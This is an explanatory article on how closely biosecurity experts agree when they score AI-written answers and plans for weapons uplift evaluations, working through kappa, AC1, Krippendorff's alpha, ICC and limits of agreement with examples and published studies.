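# Inter-rater reliability among biosecurity experts scoring long-form AI answers

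## What biosecurity experts score and why their agreement matters

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent graders give the same answers the same scores, or rank them in the same order. It matters wherever people mark work that has no answer key, such as essays or grant applications. In AI safety, developers and government institutes ask specialists to score biology answers and plans that AI models write or help people to write. These specialists work in biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent accidental and deliberate outbreaks of disease. Their scores inform judgements about how much a model could help someone who wanted to make a biological weapon, and those judgements inform decisions about who may use the model and with what restrictions. If two competent specialists would score the same plan very differently, a decision can depend on which of them the developer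 asked.

### Long-form answers

A long-form answer is a free-text answer, protocol or plan that somebody has to judge because it can't be checked against a short answer key. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* describes the question sets they built at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), where answers are typically 100 to 400 words long. Plans can be much longer. The people who score these answers are called graders, and expert graders have specialist training in the subject. Graders use a rubric, a set of written scoring rules that often allows partial credit.

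Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen rely less on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, even though multiple-choice questions are far easier to run because a computer can mark thousands of them with no disagreement. A model can reach the right option by ruling out the wrong ones, but a person with a real problem has no list of options. Open questions are also closer to how people use chatbots. In biology, a plan can fail because one step is missing or because two sound steps are in the wrong order, and a multiple-choice answer doesn't record either mistake.

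High scores on multiple-choice tests have also become hard to interpret. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the tests of eight AI developers and found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most published benchmarks. They argued that a low score is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous, because the questions leave out much of real laboratory work. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety document that accompanies a release) reported that the model scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test where experts averaged 0.221. Yet in open-ended work, the company found weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch.

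### Where experts do the scoring

In the simplest arrangement, an evaluator puts a fixed list of questions to a model and graders mark the answers. OpenAI did this for two models that anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the questions and detailed rubrics, which OpenAI designed with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with national-security experience of dangerous biological agents. Another AI model marked the answers. OpenAI checked its marks against the judgement of one trusted biosecurity expert and adjusted the rubric accordingly.

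Expert time is scarce, so this division of labour makes sense. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also automate most of their grading, and typically have experts mark 50 answers from each new AI system to check whether the automated grader still agrees with them. But this makes the experts' marks the standard for all the other grades, and an automated grader tuned to one idiosyncratic expert will repeat that expert's idiosyncrasies across the answers it grades.

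Experts also score plans written by people in uplift studies, which compare people with and without access to an AI model on the same task. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical weapons project. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts then graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

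The number of graders varies widely between studies. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), each plan received four to six independent gradings from technical experts who knew the science and operational experts who knew how violent groups work. In the trial for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a single expert graded every plan with the rubric.

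In expert probing, a form of red teaming, a specialist works with a model on a problem in their own field, without fixed questions, and then judges how much it helped. Anthropic's experts use two scales for this. Uplift runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Feasibility runs from 0 (fundamental errors across several steps) to 3 (a complete plan that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes).

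Some expert testing of AI models produces an overall verdict but no numerical scores. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to draw threat ideas out of the GPT-6.2 Astra model. OpenAI published their overall verdict, that the model was weak at this, and withheld the specific findings as too sensitive. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, similarly describes technical conversations with a model and concludes that the model gave experts meaningful help. Readers cannot tell from such a verdict whether two experts working separately would have reached it.

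### From an answer to a score

This invented, harmless question illustrates how experts arrive at a score: "A teaching laboratory grows baker's yeast in liquid overnight. This week the yeast is growing half as fast as last week. What would you check?"

The answer has three checks. The first is to test the incubator's temperature with a second thermometer, because the display may be wrong. The second is to grow yeast overnight in both the new batch of nutrient liquid and a leftover bottle of the old one, because the new batch may be faulty. If the cause is still unclear, the third is to start a fresh culture from the freezer, because the current one may be in poor condition. The answer leaves out how to measure growth and when to stop.

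Two graders score it out of 10. Grader A manages a research laboratory, and Grader B teaches first-year students.

| Criterion | Standard for full marks | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes (0–4) | Three plausible causes, each with a reason | 4 | 4 |
| Order (0–3) | The checks come in an efficient order | 3 | 2 |
| Workability (0–3) | A trained person could follow the plan without help | 3 | 1 |
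| Total | | 10 | 7 |

Both graders find three plausible causes in the answer. Grader A gives full marks for the order of the checks because the five-minute check comes first. Grader B points out that the two overnight checks could run at the same time, so doing them in turn wastes a day. They disagree more about workability. Any technician in Grader A's laboratory would know how to measure yeast growth and for how long, but Grader B has watched students choose different methods and stopping times and get opposite results.

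The rubric doesn't define how "efficient" or how well "trained", so each grader judged from experience. If the pass mark were 8, the answer would pass with one grader and fail with the other. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that disagreement between experts can be a sign of poor grading guidance or of a poor grader. Here the guidance is poor, and neither grader made a mistake. Adding a sentence about who the plan is for would probably remove most of the difference between their scores.

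### Agreement is not accuracy

Reliability is how closely graders agree. Graders can agree perfectly on a score that lacks validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is meant to measure.

Suppose the next question asks how to find out whether a month in the refrigerator kills the yeast, and the AI answers that you can compare how cloudy the liquid is before and after. Both graders give it full marks, since they use cloudiness every day to track how yeast grows. But dead cells that stay intact also cloud the liquid, so the test would show little change even if all the yeast died. The graders agree completely, but both are wrong because they judged a test for stored yeast by their experience with growing cultures. Adding another grader with the same training would probably have made the agreement look even better.

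Anthropic has used an automated test of biological design for several models and now plans to drop it. The company warns that the test's scoring rules may pass some designs that would not work and fail some valid approaches. A program can apply those rules with perfect consistency, but this does not correct flaws in the rules themselves.

Any score for a written plan has limited validity, because someone may still fail to carry out a plan that reads well. Anthropic calls its text-based trials "imperfect proxies" for real situations, which also involve hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Adding graders would not solve this problem. Reliability still matters, because scores that depend heavily on who gave them cannot be a good measure of anything about the answers.

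### Three sources of difference

Scores differ because answers vary in quality, graders vary in strictness, and a particular grader may read a particular answer in an unusual way. Strictness is a grader's tendency to score lower or higher than colleagues across all answers. To separate strictness from the other two causes, several graders have to score the same answers. The table below shows the scores Graders A and B each gave to the yeast answer and two weaker answers to the same question.

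| | Grader A | Grader B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast answer above | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Second answer | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Third answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Each score breaks up into four parts:

score = overall average + answer + grader + remainder

The overall average is 6. The yeast answer stands 2.5 points above it. Grader A scores 1 point above the overall average and Grader B 1 point below. Grader A's 10 is therefore 6 + 2.5 + 1 + 0.5, and Grader B's 7 is 6 + 2.5 − 1 − 0.5. Of the three points between them, two come from strictness and one from the way each of them read this answer. (The remainder also contains plain chance, such as a tired afternoon. To separate chance from a settled reading, the same grader would have to score the same answer twice.)

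A difference in strictness alone doesn't change the order of the answers, and an evaluator who knows its size can subtract it. It distorts results when scores are compared with a fixed pass mark, or when different graders score different groups. If Grader A scored every plan from the AI group of an uplift study and Grader B scored every plan from the internet group, the AI would appear to add two points even if it added nothing. Differences in reading are harder to deal with, because they can change which answer ranks highest, and subtraction can't remove them.

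In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three chemical and biological safety experts scored the same material. One was consistently stricter than the other two, scored in steps of five, and never used the top of the scale for harmful responses.

Expert probing seldom shows so clearly why raters disagree. When Anthropic had chemistry experts rate the uplift from Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Because the experts were rating scenarios they had developed themselves with the model, the scores alone can't show whether the third was stricter, had a worse conversation, had a harder problem, or had a different idea of what counts as help.

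### What depends on the scores

Developers define risk thresholds in advance and attach safeguards to them. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new kinds. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, but treats it as having reached CB-1. It therefore runs real-time classifiers to guard the model's use, controls who can be exempted from them, and protects the model against theft.

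OpenAI has a similar system, in which a "High" rating for biological and chemical capability activates safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* records this rating for ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports it for both GPT-6.2 models in November 2026.

Scores that are too low can leave a dangerous model with weak protection, but inflated scores can shut out legitimate scientists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites help with new medical treatments as the reason for wanting to widen access to a model that the company also considers risky.

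Some decisions depend heavily on expert scores, even though these are only one input alongside automated tests. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that the finding depended on subjective judgements from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. With a panel that small, replacing one person could noticeably change the results.

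It is also not always clear what a given score implies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's statement about a later exercise that no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and asks what higher score would have triggered CB-2. The low scores could reflect weak reports or strict graders. One way to find out would be to have the same graders score a plan that has already worked.

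The Beam trial shows how much can depend on one grader's reading of one plan. The trial compared how much the Beam model and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices, and was meant to inform Beam's release. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, one participant in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85% of the group's combined score, while everyone else in the group scored roughly 10 points in total. The report cites the small sample and large outlier and does not rank the two models on these results. It does conclude that neither gives novices material help. That conclusion also depends on one expert's scores, and there was no second grader to show whether the 56 was a fair mark.

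## How agreement between graders is measured

Measuring agreement requires at least two graders to score the same answers independently. Many statistics summarise how closely their scores match. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark warn in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that one dataset can earn any label from "poor" to "almost perfect", depending on the coefficient. It is safer to choose the statistic before seeing any scores, because researchers could otherwise pick the most flattering number. The choice depends on the kind of score and how the evaluator will use it.

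| Kind of score | Main statistic | Worth reporting beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Kappa | Percent agreement, separately for passes and fails |
| A few ordered steps, such as 0–4 | Weighted kappa for two graders, Krippendorff's alpha for more | How often scores differ by more than one step |
| 0–100, or a total over many rubric items | Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Limits of agreement, in points |

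### Pass or fail

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same score. With three or more graders, some studies count only the answers on which all graders agree, while others average the percent agreement across every pair. Adding a grader can lower the share on which all graders agree but never raise it, so that figure isn't comparable between panels of different sizes.

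Some of this agreement is luck. Two graders who tossed a coin for every verdict would still agree on about half the answers. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two graders' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. Suppose that, of 100 answers, both graders pass 46, both fail another 46, and each passes 4 that the other fails. Each grader has passed half the answers, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. They agree on 92 answers, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance agreement, and negative when the graders agree less often than chance would predict.

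### When almost every answer fails

Results in this field can be lopsided. In the Beam trial, one participant earned about 85% of a group's points. Suppose two graders both fail 90 answers, both pass 2, and again disagree on 8, with each passing 4 that the other fails. They still agree on 92%, but each now passes only 6 answers. Chance agreement rises to 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, and kappa falls to about 0.29.

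The number of disagreements hasn't changed. But two graders who each failed 94 answers at random would agree on about 89 of the 100, so the observed 92 is only slightly better than chance. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox.

In real data too, kappa can be lower where graders agree more often. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged whether AI models had answered 200 medical questions correctly. On answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was right only 13.6% of the time, pairs of physicians agreed 89.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.618. On answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B, which were more evenly split between right and wrong, they agreed only 82.9% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.656.

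Some researchers prefer coefficients that lopsided scores don't lower. For pass/fail scores, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes chance agreement at 0.5 whatever the graders' pass rates, so it equals 2 × observed agreement − 1. Statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the graders' average pass rate. That value shrinks as scores become more lopsided, so AC1 tends to rise where kappa falls. The table gives kappa, PABAK and AC1 for the two examples above and for a third, in which the graders never pass the same answer.

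| Both pass | Both fail | Split | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 90 | 8 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 92 | 8 | 92% | −0.04 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue that AC1 might always be the appropriate choice. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, but kappa was 0.04. AC1 was 0.88, which Zec and colleagues consider much more plausible.

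Their data also support the opposite conclusion. On the type of trial design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78, and the low kappa reflected a real problem that the high AC1 hid. One of the three evaluators never chose "community", so there was no trial that all three classed as community, and Zec and colleagues say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs.

PABAK has a similar weakness. *Navigating the Spectrum*, which compares AI findings on chest X-rays with those of radiologists, objects that PABAK discards informative differences in how common each diagnosis is and implies that half of all patients have each disease. A 50% pass rate would be just as unrealistic for plans that hardly anyone could carry out.

 

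It helps to report agreement on passes and fails separately, because agreement on obvious failures is little evidence that the graders would recognise a dangerous plan. In the second row of the table, the two graders gave 12 passes in total, and the other grader agreed with 4 of them (33%). They gave 188 fails, and the other grader agreed with 180 (96%). Replacing one grader with the other would change four of the six answers that pass. A reader could suspect this from the kappa of 0.29 but not from the AC1 of 0.91. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes how kappa can drop below zero while AC1 stays close to the raw agreement when all the agreement falls in one category, as in the third row.

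Habit and software also influence which coefficient evaluators choose. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, attributes part of kappa's popularity to a lack of alternatives in statistical packages. Free tools such as irrCAC, a package for the programming language R, now calculate kappa, AC1, Krippendorff's alpha and several others from the same scores, so an evaluator can check whether a conclusion depends on the coefficient.

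### A few ordered steps

Many rubrics use a short scale, such as Anthropic's 0 to 4 for uplift. Ordinary kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 0 against a 4. Weighted kappa instead charges a penalty that grows with the distance between the two scores:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty equals the distance between the two graders' scores. Quadratic weights square that distance, so a gap of two steps receives four times the penalty of a gap of one.

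In a hypothetical example, two graders score 50 answers from 1 to 3. They give the same score to 30 answers, and each gives fifteen 1s, twenty 2s and fifteen 3s. With quadratic weights, the penalty for a disagreement is the square of the gap between the two scores, and pairing the scores at random would produce an average penalty of 1.2. If all 20 disagreements are one step apart, the observed average is 20 × 1 / 50 = 0.4, and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.67. If all 20 are between a 1 and a 3, the observed average is 20 × 4 / 50 = 1.6, and weighted kappa is −0.33. Ordinary kappa is 0.39 in both cases. Linear weights, which use the gap itself, would give 0.52 and 0.05, so a report should state which weights it used.

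Krippendorff's alpha has a similar formula but allows any number of graders and missing scores:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The evaluator chooses a penalty for each pair of scores. For unordered categories, the penalty is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared distance between them. Observed disagreement is the average penalty between scores for the same answer. Expected disagreement is the average penalty between any two scores in the pool, regardless of answer or grader. An answer with only one score is excluded because it has no other score to compare.

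Because alpha pools the graders' scores, it penalizes differences in strictness slightly more than kappa does. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment (2002)* explains that Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each grader's own pass rate. When those rates differ, kappa deducts less for chance than alpha does. Both measures have the prevalence problem, and both are 0.29 for the example with 90 joint fails and 2 joint passes.

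Alpha can also show how much agreement depends on what graders are asked to judge. When the physicians in the German study rated each question as easy, medium or hard, alpha was only 0.208, with an easy–hard disagreement counting four times as much as a one-step disagreement. For the correctness of the answers, Philipp and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.598. The two figures use different penalties for disagreement, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large for one panel working on one set of questions. An evaluator who asks for several judgements about each plan should therefore calculate a coefficient for each judgement.

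The number of steps on the scale also affects agreement. In *EPIQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral students with biomedical training rated 120 test questions about epidemiology papers, rather than answers to them. They scored features such as clarity from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). All three gave the same score in 47.5% to 68.8% of cases, depending on the part of the test. Merging "acceptable" with "good" raised agreement above 91% in every part.

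Merging steps on a rating scale cannot lower percent agreement, because scores that already matched still match. Wei and colleagues conclude that the students mostly differed over small differences in quality, and 82% to 88% of the disagreements were between scores of 2 and 3. But "poor" scores were rare, and the study gives no chance-corrected coefficient. Three graders who each called 3% of the items poor at random would all agree on about 91% of the items.

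The disagreements about "poor" items were also larger than they appear in the summary. In the part of the test with the lowest exact agreement, the students split over whether an item was acceptable in 8.5% of cases. In most of these (7.5% of all cases), one student called the item poor and another called it good, the widest disagreement the scale allowed. It is therefore better to collect scores on the finer scale and report both the original and merged versions, since merged steps can't be separated later.

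### Scores out of 100

On a 100-point scale, graders who give 71 and 72 haven't matched exactly, so percent agreement and ordinary kappa are of little use. The usual choice is the ICC, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + unwanted variance)

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The most important difference between them is whether some graders being stricter than others counts as unwanted variance. Variance is a measure of spread, calculated as the average squared distance from the mean.

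Suppose Grader A gives five answers 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and Grader B gives the same answers 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. They rank the answers identically, but Grader B is always two points more generous. The calculation starts with three quantities, which statisticians call mean squares:

| Mean square | How to calculate it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Variance of the answers' average scores (3, 5, 6, 8, 9) × number of graders | 5.7 × 2 = 11.4 |
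| Graders | Variance of the graders' average scores (5.2, 7.2) × number of answers | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Remainder | Variance left after removing the answer and grader effects | 0 |

With n answers and k graders, the two main forms are:

consistency ICC = (answers − remainder) / (answers + (k − 1) × remainder)

absolute-agreement ICC = (answers − remainder) / (answers + (k − 1) × remainder + (k / n) × (graders − remainder))

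The consistency ICC excludes differences in graders' strictness, so here it is 11.4 / 11.4 = 1. The absolute-agreement ICC, which many papers write as ICC(2,1), is 11.4 / (11.4 + 0.4 × 10) = 0.74.

The absolute-agreement ICC is the right form when differences in graders' strictness can distort the result, as with a fixed pass mark or when different graders score different answers. The consistency ICC is enough when only the ranking matters and every grader scores every answer (a crossed design). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign that the graders differ in strictness.

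For studies in which every answer has a different set of graders, Koo and Li recommend a one-way ICC, which can't separate differences in grader strictness from the remaining error. Large projects often fall between this design and a fully crossed one, with a few graders sharing the answers in overlapping batches. Researchers sometimes analyse such data as if they came from one of those two designs. Ten Hove and colleagues consider this a mistake and offer versions of the ICC for incomplete designs.

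The two guidelines also differ in emphasis on whether to treat graders as "fixed", meaning the only people of interest, or as a sample from a wider pool. Koo and Li accept treating graders as fixed when researchers don't intend to generalise beyond them. Ten Hove and colleagues think this treatment is rarely, if ever, appropriate. Their advice is better for biosecurity grading, because the aim is to find out whether another qualified specialist would have given similar scores.

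An ICC can describe one grader's scores or the average of several. For an average of k graders, the unwanted variance shrinks:

average-grader ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + unwanted variance / k)

In the example, the variance between answers is 5.7 and the variance from strictness is 2. The single-grader ICC is 5.7 / 7.7 = 0.74, and the ICC for the average of both graders is 5.7 / 6.7 = 0.85. The difference can be much larger with a large panel. *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* reports an ICC of 0.51 for a single rater and 1.00 for the average of all 265 in one group's ratings of completeness. If one expert will eventually grade each plan, the single-grader ICC is the relevant one, even if five experts took part in the pilot.

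### When the answers are much alike

The prevalence problem also affects the ICC. Because the ICC compares disagreement with the spread of the answers' scores, it falls when the answers are similar in quality, even if the graders disagree no more than before. Suppose Graders A and B score five answers of more even quality. Grader A gives them 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, and Grader B is again two points higher on each. The variance between answers is now 0.5 instead of 5.7, and the absolute-agreement ICC drops from 0.74 to 0.20.

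*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a package of research skills helped AI models plan an analysis of lung-cancer data. Two experts scored 21 outputs on a 7-point scale without knowing which models had used the package. The single-expert intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for overall quality was −0.15.

A share of variance can't be negative, but an estimate of it can be when the answers' average scores vary less than expected from the graders' remaining disagreement. Liljequist and colleagues regard a negative ICC as simply a bad estimate, which is more likely in a small sample. The ICC for the two experts' average was even lower, at −0.36, because the averaging formula pushes a negative value further from zero, so it isn't separate evidence of worse agreement.

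The experts' scores were fairly close, differing by 0.67 points on average, but the outputs also scored close to one another. Those written with the package averaged 5.50 and the others 5.11, and the study's effect size implies a typical spread of only about half a point within each group. Two experts who gave every output a 5 or a 6 at random would differ by half a point on average, yet their ICC would be around zero. It's unclear from the scores whether the experts were poor judges or the outputs were too similar to tell apart. Yao and colleagues mention both possibilities, along with a weak rating form and too little training for the experts.

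They also stress that the experts' average difference of 0.67 was larger than the package's apparent benefit of 0.39. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't settle whether the benefit was real, because 0.67 is a gap between two people scoring one output, while 0.39 is a difference between averages over 12 and 9 outputs, and averaging cancels out some of the individual disagreement. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit, −0.04 to 0.90, is more informative. It shows that the package may have helped considerably or not at all.

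Adding a few obviously terrible answers would have raised the ICC without making the experts any better at telling the original 21 apart. An evaluator should measure agreement on answers that vary about as much as the ones the graders will score.

### Disagreement in points

Limits of agreement avoid this dependence on the spread of the answers, because they express disagreement in points. The evaluator subtracts one grader's score from the other's for each answer, then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the differences:

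limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, about 95% of them should fall between the limits. Suppose two graders score ten plans out of 100, and Grader B's scores minus Grader A's are 2, 14, −3, 9, 5, 12, −6, 8, 1 and 8. The mean difference is 5 and the standard deviation is 6.4, so the limits are about −8 and 18. Grader B scores 5 points higher on average, but could plausibly score any one plan 8 points lower or 18 points higher than Grader A. If the pass mark is 60, a plan that Grader A scored at 50 might well pass with Grader B.

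Limits of agreement calculated from only ten plans are rough, and a single pair of limits can mislead if disagreement varies along the scale. For example, graders may all score hopeless plans close to 0 but differ by 30 points on a promising one. Plotting each difference against the plan's average score would show this. Limits of agreement also don't show whether a gap of 18 points is large compared with the differences between plans, so they work best alongside an ICC.

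### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often describe coefficients in words. The most common labels for kappa are the ones Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists them as "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above 0.80. It adds that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but thought them useful.

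For the ICC, Koo and Li suggest the labels "poor" below 0.5, "moderate" up to 0.75, "good" up to 0.9 and "excellent" above 0.9. They say there are no standard values for acceptable reliability, and they intend their labels for studies with at least 30 varied subjects and three raters. They apply the labels to the whole 95% confidence interval. In their example, an ICC of 0.932 has an interval from 0.879 to 0.965, so they call the reliability "good" to "excellent".

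These conditions are easily lost when one paper takes its labels from another. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, which describes a collection of emotional speech recordings, cites Koo and Li for a scale on which any ICC of 0.75 or higher is "excellent", but on Koo and Li's own scale an ICC of 0.80 is "good".

Labels for one coefficient can't safely be applied to another either. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the Landis and Koch scale for AC1. In the example with 90 joint fails, agreement on that scale would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, although both are calculated from the same scores.

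Liljequist and colleagues argue that whether an ICC is good enough should depend on how people will use the scores. An ICC of 0.74 may be adequate for comparing two models' averages over hundreds of answers in a crossed design. It is much less adequate for deciding whether a single plan meets a threshold when the plan scores two points below it and the graders differ by two points in strictness.

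## What published studies report about expert agreement

Studies of AI and biological risk seldom publish a figure for how closely their graders agreed. Two that do found high agreement. *FUSE* reports ICCs of 0.91 and 0.85 for three safety experts, and *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.93 for two graders. Several better-known exercises relied on a single expert, asked a second expert to confirm the first's scores, or averaged the experts' scores.

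The two high figures are weaker evidence than they look. Both studies used answers that varied widely, which raises agreement coefficients. And the graders in BioDisclose judged how much detail an answer gave, which is easier than judging whether a plan would work.

### Three experts in FUSE

The three experts in FUSE scored 50 conversations in which another AI tried over five rounds to get dangerous help from a model, and 50 answers to technical questions. They gave each conversation a defence score for how well the model resisted, and each answer a harm score for how complete and usable its risky content was. A higher defence score therefore means a safer model, while a higher harm score means a more dangerous answer. Each score runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of four sub-scores of 0 to 25.

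The experts worked independently. Their score sheets did not show the model's name or the score from the AI judge that marked the rest of the material.

| | Defence (50 conversations) | Harm (50 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| ICC for one expert, absolute agreement | 0.91 (95% interval 0.85–0.95) | 0.85 (0.76–0.90) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 (0.68–0.85) | 0.82 (0.69–0.89) |
| Kappa for the overall verdict | 0.71 | 0.68 |
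| The three experts' average scores | 62.9, 62.1, 51.2 | 46.1, 43.7, 36.3 |

The ICC suggests that the experts agreed better on defence than on harm, but alpha suggests the opposite. The gap between the coefficients is odd, because with 50 items and three graders who all score everything, alpha with squared distances should be almost identical to this form of the ICC, or about 0.91 for defence. The published alpha of 0.80 was probably calculated with a different penalty for disagreement, or from something other than the total scores. A report that quotes only the 0.91 gives the most favourable of the three figures.

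The verdicts matter most when a decision depends on the category. If the experts called conversations safe, borderline or unsafe about as often as the AI judge did, a kappa of 0.71 would mean that two experts gave the same verdict on about 84% of conversations.

Much of the disagreement came from the strict expert, who averaged 11 points below the other two on defence and 9 below on harm. This expert tended to score in steps of five, which may be reasonable because the harm rubric describes a standard only at every fifth point. The expert also gave no harm sub-score above 20, but may have thought that none of the answers was operational, which is what a 25 means.

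As a check, the researchers stretched the strict expert's harm scores to fill the whole scale, and the ICC rose from 0.85 to 0.91. They rightly kept the original scores for their main results. Stretching assumes that the expert used the scale differently from the others, but the expert may instead have disagreed with them about how dangerous the answers were.

A 9-point gap in strictness is large compared with the differences between models. The AI judge's average harm scores for the 12 models, converted to the experts' scale, ranged only from 51.5 to 56.1. If each expert had scored a different group of models, differences in strictness alone could have changed the ranking.

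The three experts' scores also provided a check on the AI judge, GPT-4o mini, a small older model. The judge averaged 82.5 on defence and 60.4 on harm, while even the highest-scoring expert averaged 62.9 and 46.1. It therefore overrated both the models' resistance and the danger of their answers. A comparison with only one expert could not have shown whether the judge was generous or the expert was strict.

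The judge's errors were also largest on the conversations that mattered most for defence, those that most of the experts called unsafe. Its median score was 46 points above the experts' average on these conversations, compared with 3.5 points above on those that most of the experts called safe.

A good automated grader could match the experts' average score more closely than the experts match each other, because an average of several experts is more reliable than one expert. FUSE argues that this is impossible, but at the reported level of agreement, the average of the three defence scores would have an ICC of about 0.97.

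### How the choice of answers affects the result

The researchers drew the 100 items from material that the AI judge had already scored. The judge had rated 31 of the 50 conversations safe, 11 borderline and 8 unsafe, so the experts saw a mixture of clear successes and clear failures, which raises the ICC.

The published averages give a minimum for how much scores varied between conversations. The variance of the three experts' average defence scores is about 43. The total unwanted variance must be at least this large, since it also includes disagreement about particular conversations. With an ICC of 0.912, the variance between conversations is 0.912 / 0.088 = 10.4 times the unwanted variance, so it is at least 443, or a standard deviation of at least 21 points. The same calculation for harm gives a standard deviation of at least 12 points.

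If the items had varied half as much while the experts disagreed by just as many points, the variance between items would have been a quarter as large, and the ICC would have been 0.72 for defence and 0.59 for harm. Both values count as "moderate" agreement on Koo and Li's scale, even though the experts would have been no worse at grading.

Plans from one uplift study could easily be this similar, particularly if nearly all the participants were novices who failed at similar points. The ICC can even be negative, as it was in Yao and colleagues' study of lung-cancer analyses.

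The type of material also limits what FUSE can show about biosecurity plans. Defence scoring depends partly on whether a model kept refusing, which a careful reader can often see without specialist training. Harm scoring is closer to a biosecurity specialist's work, but half of the 200 questions were about chemistry, and three-quarters came from public tests of laboratory safety and protocols. Experts may also agree more easily on a reply to a single question than on a long plan with many connected steps.

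### Agreement on how much an answer reveals

BioDisclose tests how much risky biomedical detail AI models reveal. Its rubric has four levels: a refusal, general concepts, some specific technical details, and a complete workflow. Two graders independently assigned a level to 250 of the 2,400 responses, without seeing the level a computer program had assigned. They then settled their disagreements together.

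Their kappa of 0.93 means they disagreed on very few responses. If the kappa is unweighted, they disagreed on about 9 to 13 of 250, depending on how often they used each level.

Zhu and colleagues included responses from all four levels instead of copying the natural mix. The program classified about 59% of all the responses as refusals and only 2% as complete workflows. A more even mix lowers the agreement expected by chance and so raises kappa. But it can also make the task harder, because it includes more general answers, which made up only about 5% of the full set and which graders found hardest to tell apart from answers with useful details. The sampling therefore doesn't clearly favour high agreement.

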